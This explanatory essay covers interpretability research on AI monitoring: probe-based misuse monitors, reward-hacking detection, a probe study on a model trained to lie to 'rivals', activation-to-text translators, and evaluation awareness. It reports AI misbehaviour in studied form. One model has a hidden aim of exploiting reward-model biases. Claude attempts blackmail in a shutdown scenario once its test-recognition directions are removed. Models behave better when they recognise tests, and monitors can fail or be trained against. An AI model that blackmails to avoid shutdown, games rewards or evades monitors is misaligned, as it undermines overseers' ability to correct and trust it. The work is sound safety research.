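While a "soccer" pattern represents soccer, a second-order representation would represent the fact that the model is thinking about soccer. Lindsey's fourth criterion for introspection requires something like this. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space contains such representations or only makes ordinary ones easier to use. When Claude copied a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruit, the lens showed "thinking" and "focused" as well as "orange". But such words were not typical of the J-space, and here they could reflect the instruction to concentrate.

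The gates and gate heads come closer, since they affect whether a model says something has happened to it. Zou and colleagues argue that this supports a "functional metacognitive interpretation", because the model processes information about its state and regulates whether to express it. But a mechanism that only detects anomalies could do the same without representing them as the model's own. Macar and colleagues say it is hard to distinguish simulated from genuine introspection, and somewhat unclear how to define the difference.

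None of these experiments can show whether a model experiences anything. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something means having it in the workspace, so evidence of a workspace is evidence of some degree of consciousness. Philosophers who think experience is something more could accept every result and still reject that conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues take no position. They found that ablating the J-space made Claude describe its own experience in flatter, more mechanical language. Its descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, so the J-space seems to help Claude write about experience in general.

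## When is observation enough?

Tracing how a model produces a report took many interventions because the question was about causes. Many practical questions require only prediction. For example, a barometer is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a company that wants to catch misuse needs a signal that predicts it, whether or not the signal influences the model.

### Monitors

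Anthropic and Google DeepMind both developed monitors that use a probe to check for misuse and pass suspicious cases to a language model for closer review. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic's probes read every layer and cover both the user's message and the model's answer, while DeepMind's read one middle layer and cover only the input. DeepMind applied its probes to the harder problem of cyberattacks, where existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested.

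Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. A second model then has to review only the flagged conversations, about 101 in every 10,000. Nearly all of those will be harmless, but the probe has cut the second model's work by 99% and still catches most of the harmful conversations. It would work just as well if the information it reads from the residual stream had no effect on the answer.

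Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes trained to detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Detection only requires that the signal accompany the cheating. The title's claim that models "know" they are cheating needs more evidence than accurate detection.

Observation can also help auditors decide which models to investigate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this aim. The Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation inclines a model to write, showed "reward" and "bias" even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison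 model without the hidden aim. This difference would be reason enough to look more closely, though it doesn't show that the representations caused the behaviour.

A clean reading is less informative. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the representations that the lens can read.

The most direct way to find out how often a model does something is to run it and count. Ordinary runs also avoid edits that push activations outside their natural distribution. Interventions take many experiments, and Joshi and colleagues note that people may have to label the results. Both interventions and probes need access to the model's internals, but probes can read activations during normal use without changing the answers that users receive.

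### When the correlation breaks

A monitor that is accurate under the conditions in which researchers tested it may fail when those conditions change, because its signal may stop predicting the behaviour or even predict the opposite. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how this can happen with a probe for truth.

In each trial, the prompt gave the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claimed to be an ally or a rival and asked for the bit. The model was supposed to tell allies the truth and lie to rivals.

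| User | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The secret bit and the required answer are identical in those trials, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe measures. With rivals, the two are always opposite. For any fixed set of probe scores on those trials:

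AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that tracks the required answer will therefore score below 0.5 as a truth detector, even if the activations still contain the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every trial tested. In the final layer, truth probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while probes trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. Even the 0.006 is a sign that the activations still contain information about the truth, because reversing the scores would give 0.994. Someone who had tried only the ally-trained probes and overlooked this might have concluded that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

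Testing the probe on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions for dealing with rivals. For one set of instructions, a newly trained probe and an older one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the older one had an AUROC of 0.986.

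The older probe sometimes did worse than a new one. Jayabahu applied directions from the original task to one where Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. Those directions scored as low as 0.282 in one version of the model, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000.

The comparison with Gemma has limits. The successful probes had about twice as much training data, including labelled lies, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probes may have read a leftover copy of it. On the inference task, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only later, which is evidence against simple copying there. But the models lied less consistently on that task.

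The probes' success also does not show that Gemma used the information. When Jayabahu steered the lying model along the better probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

Training can also break the correlation. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their original domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not target the probes. Jayabahu does not claim that ambiguous labels caused that failure.

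Training against a monitor is riskier still, because it rewards the model for behaving badly without setting off the monitor. If the model doesn't use the signal the monitor reads, training can remove that signal without affecting the behaviour. A signal that the behaviour depends on should be harder to remove. Causal evidence can therefore help researchers choose a monitor, even though the monitor only has to predict the behaviour.

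### Does a useful method need a causal explanation?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues propose starting with a practical goal and choosing a proxy task that objectively tests progress towards it. They recommend trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and developing more complex ones only if those fail.

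The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024, it judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. The scores improved, but it was unclear how much the improvement mattered. The team learned more by testing a prediction that probes built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, and finding that they mostly didn't.

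Joshi and colleagues instead argue that failures of this kind were predictable, because the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new conditions. On their account, researchers could use causal analysis to identify which assumption to check before relying on a method elsewhere. Their argument would be more persuasive if they had predicted such failures in advance. They list as an open question whether researchers can use causal criteria to predict which prompts an edit will work on before making it.

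Jayabahu's experiment is a small example of what such analysis can add. Both of Llama's probes would have passed a test with only allies, however many trials it included. A researcher who compares the labels can see, before collecting any data, that the test also needs rivals. But once the test includes them, ordinary accuracy is enough to reveal the problem, without any explanation of how the model computes its answer.

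When the task is to sort inputs into two classes, Joshi and colleagues require only a representation in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. A monitor can therefore be useful even if its direction mixes several concepts, as long as the mixture still separates the inputs the monitor is used on.

The harder problem for the pragmatic approach is noticing when a proxy task no longer tracks the goal. The forum review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* notes that the DeepMind team recommends challenging one's own proxies but doesn't explain when or how to do this, or who should be responsible. Researchers may be suspicious of a sudden perfect score, but they could easily mistake gradual improvement on the proxy for progress toward the goal.

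### Translating activations into text

Monitoring a model's outputs may also become less reliable as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring methods and that some of the most useful ones could degrade.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) says that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason it gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable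 enough to be the main defence.

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained on several Claude models. It consists of two copies of the model under study:

activation h → first copy → text → second copy → reconstructed activation ĥ

The first copy of the model describes the activation in words, and the second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that bring the recovered activation ĥ closer to the original h. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that the test is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no correct translation to compare the description with.

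A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but individual statements in the text may still be false. Suppose the first copy wrote "the user is a doctor" whenever the activation encoded a medical question. The second copy could learn to reconstruct activations for medical questions from that phrase, even if most users were patients. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods producing free text may confabulate.

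Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions contained information they could verify, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. The researchers checked the main findings from their safety audits with other methods, such as changing the prompt. These checks provide better evidence than reconstruction alone, because a translator's mistakes would not necessarily affect the other methods.

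*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that, during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's translations indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never said so. The translations also indicated this awareness in 4% of ordinary conversations used as controls, so a rate just above 5% would be weak evidence of awareness. Even a perfect translation could not show whether the awareness changed what the model did.

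### Does a model behave well because it recognises a test?

Anthropic faced this question before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. In an experiment described in the system card, Anthropic's safety report on the model, researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team uses this experiment as its main example of pragmatic interpretability.

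Gurnee and colleagues ran a more detailed experiment on the same model. In their scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As Claude read the emails, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". These readings suggest that Claude registered both the opportunity for blackmail and that the set-up was artificial, but they don't show which of these influenced its decision.

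The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and artificiality and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Ordinary runs | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The ordinary runs alone would have been misleading. Claude didn't attempt blackmail in the runs where it mentioned a test or in the about 50 where it didn't, so comparing the two groups would have shown no difference. Intervening did reveal a difference, probably because Claude often recognises a test without saying so.

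Claude had reasons to behave well besides recognising the test. With the directions removed, it still declined to blackmail anyone in 167 of 180 runs, often reasoning that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. The 7% rate of attempts comes from an edited model in six versions of an extreme scenario, so it does not estimate how often Claude would attempt blackmail in real use.

One objection is that Claude might notice the edit and so have another reason to suspect a test, since Claude models can sometimes detect an injected concept. In the detection experiments, however, the prompt usually told the model that an injection was possible. A more suspicious model would also probably behave better, so the suspicion would tend to hide the effect rather than create it.

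Side effects are a more serious concern. The edit removed the direction for "fake", which the lens had also shown when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug and when Opus 4.5 was reading forged search results. Removing it may affect how Claude handles falsehood in general. The edited model treated the shutdown as real in its reasoning, which fits the intended explanation. But that explanation would be much less convincing if removing unrelated, equally active directions also led to blackmail.

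The edit may also have been incomplete. Claude almost stopped mentioning tests, but it may still have recognised some of them. In that case, the experiment would underestimate how much recognition matters.

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how a comparison model can help detect side effects. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when asked to reflect, then tested it without asking for any reflection. On a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22. The same edit left the original model at 0.25, so general damage probably doesn't explain the increase.

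On a second test, which used role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, removing 63 such directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48. Some of the effect on this test may therefore have been unrelated to the new training.

### How much evidence does each claim need?

The table uses the example of a model that recognises a test to show the least evidence that would support each kind of claim.

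| Type of claim | Example | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | A probe's score predicts whether the model will misbehave | Better accuracy than a simple baseline on new cases that resemble those the monitor will meet |
| Is caused by | The model behaves well because it recognises the test | A change in behaviour when researchers alter the recognition, with checks that the edit worked and that comparable edits don't have the same effect |
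| Is computed this way | The model notices signs of a test, combines them, and then rejects the harmful action | Successful predictions about interventions on each step, including on new kinds of input, where rival explanations predict something else, and evidence that the edits work through routes the model normally uses |
| Is known to the model | The model can tell that it has recognised a test | Reports that change with the internal state while the prompt stays the same, that are more accurate than guesses from the prompt, and that depend on the state itself rather than on a side effect of the intervention |
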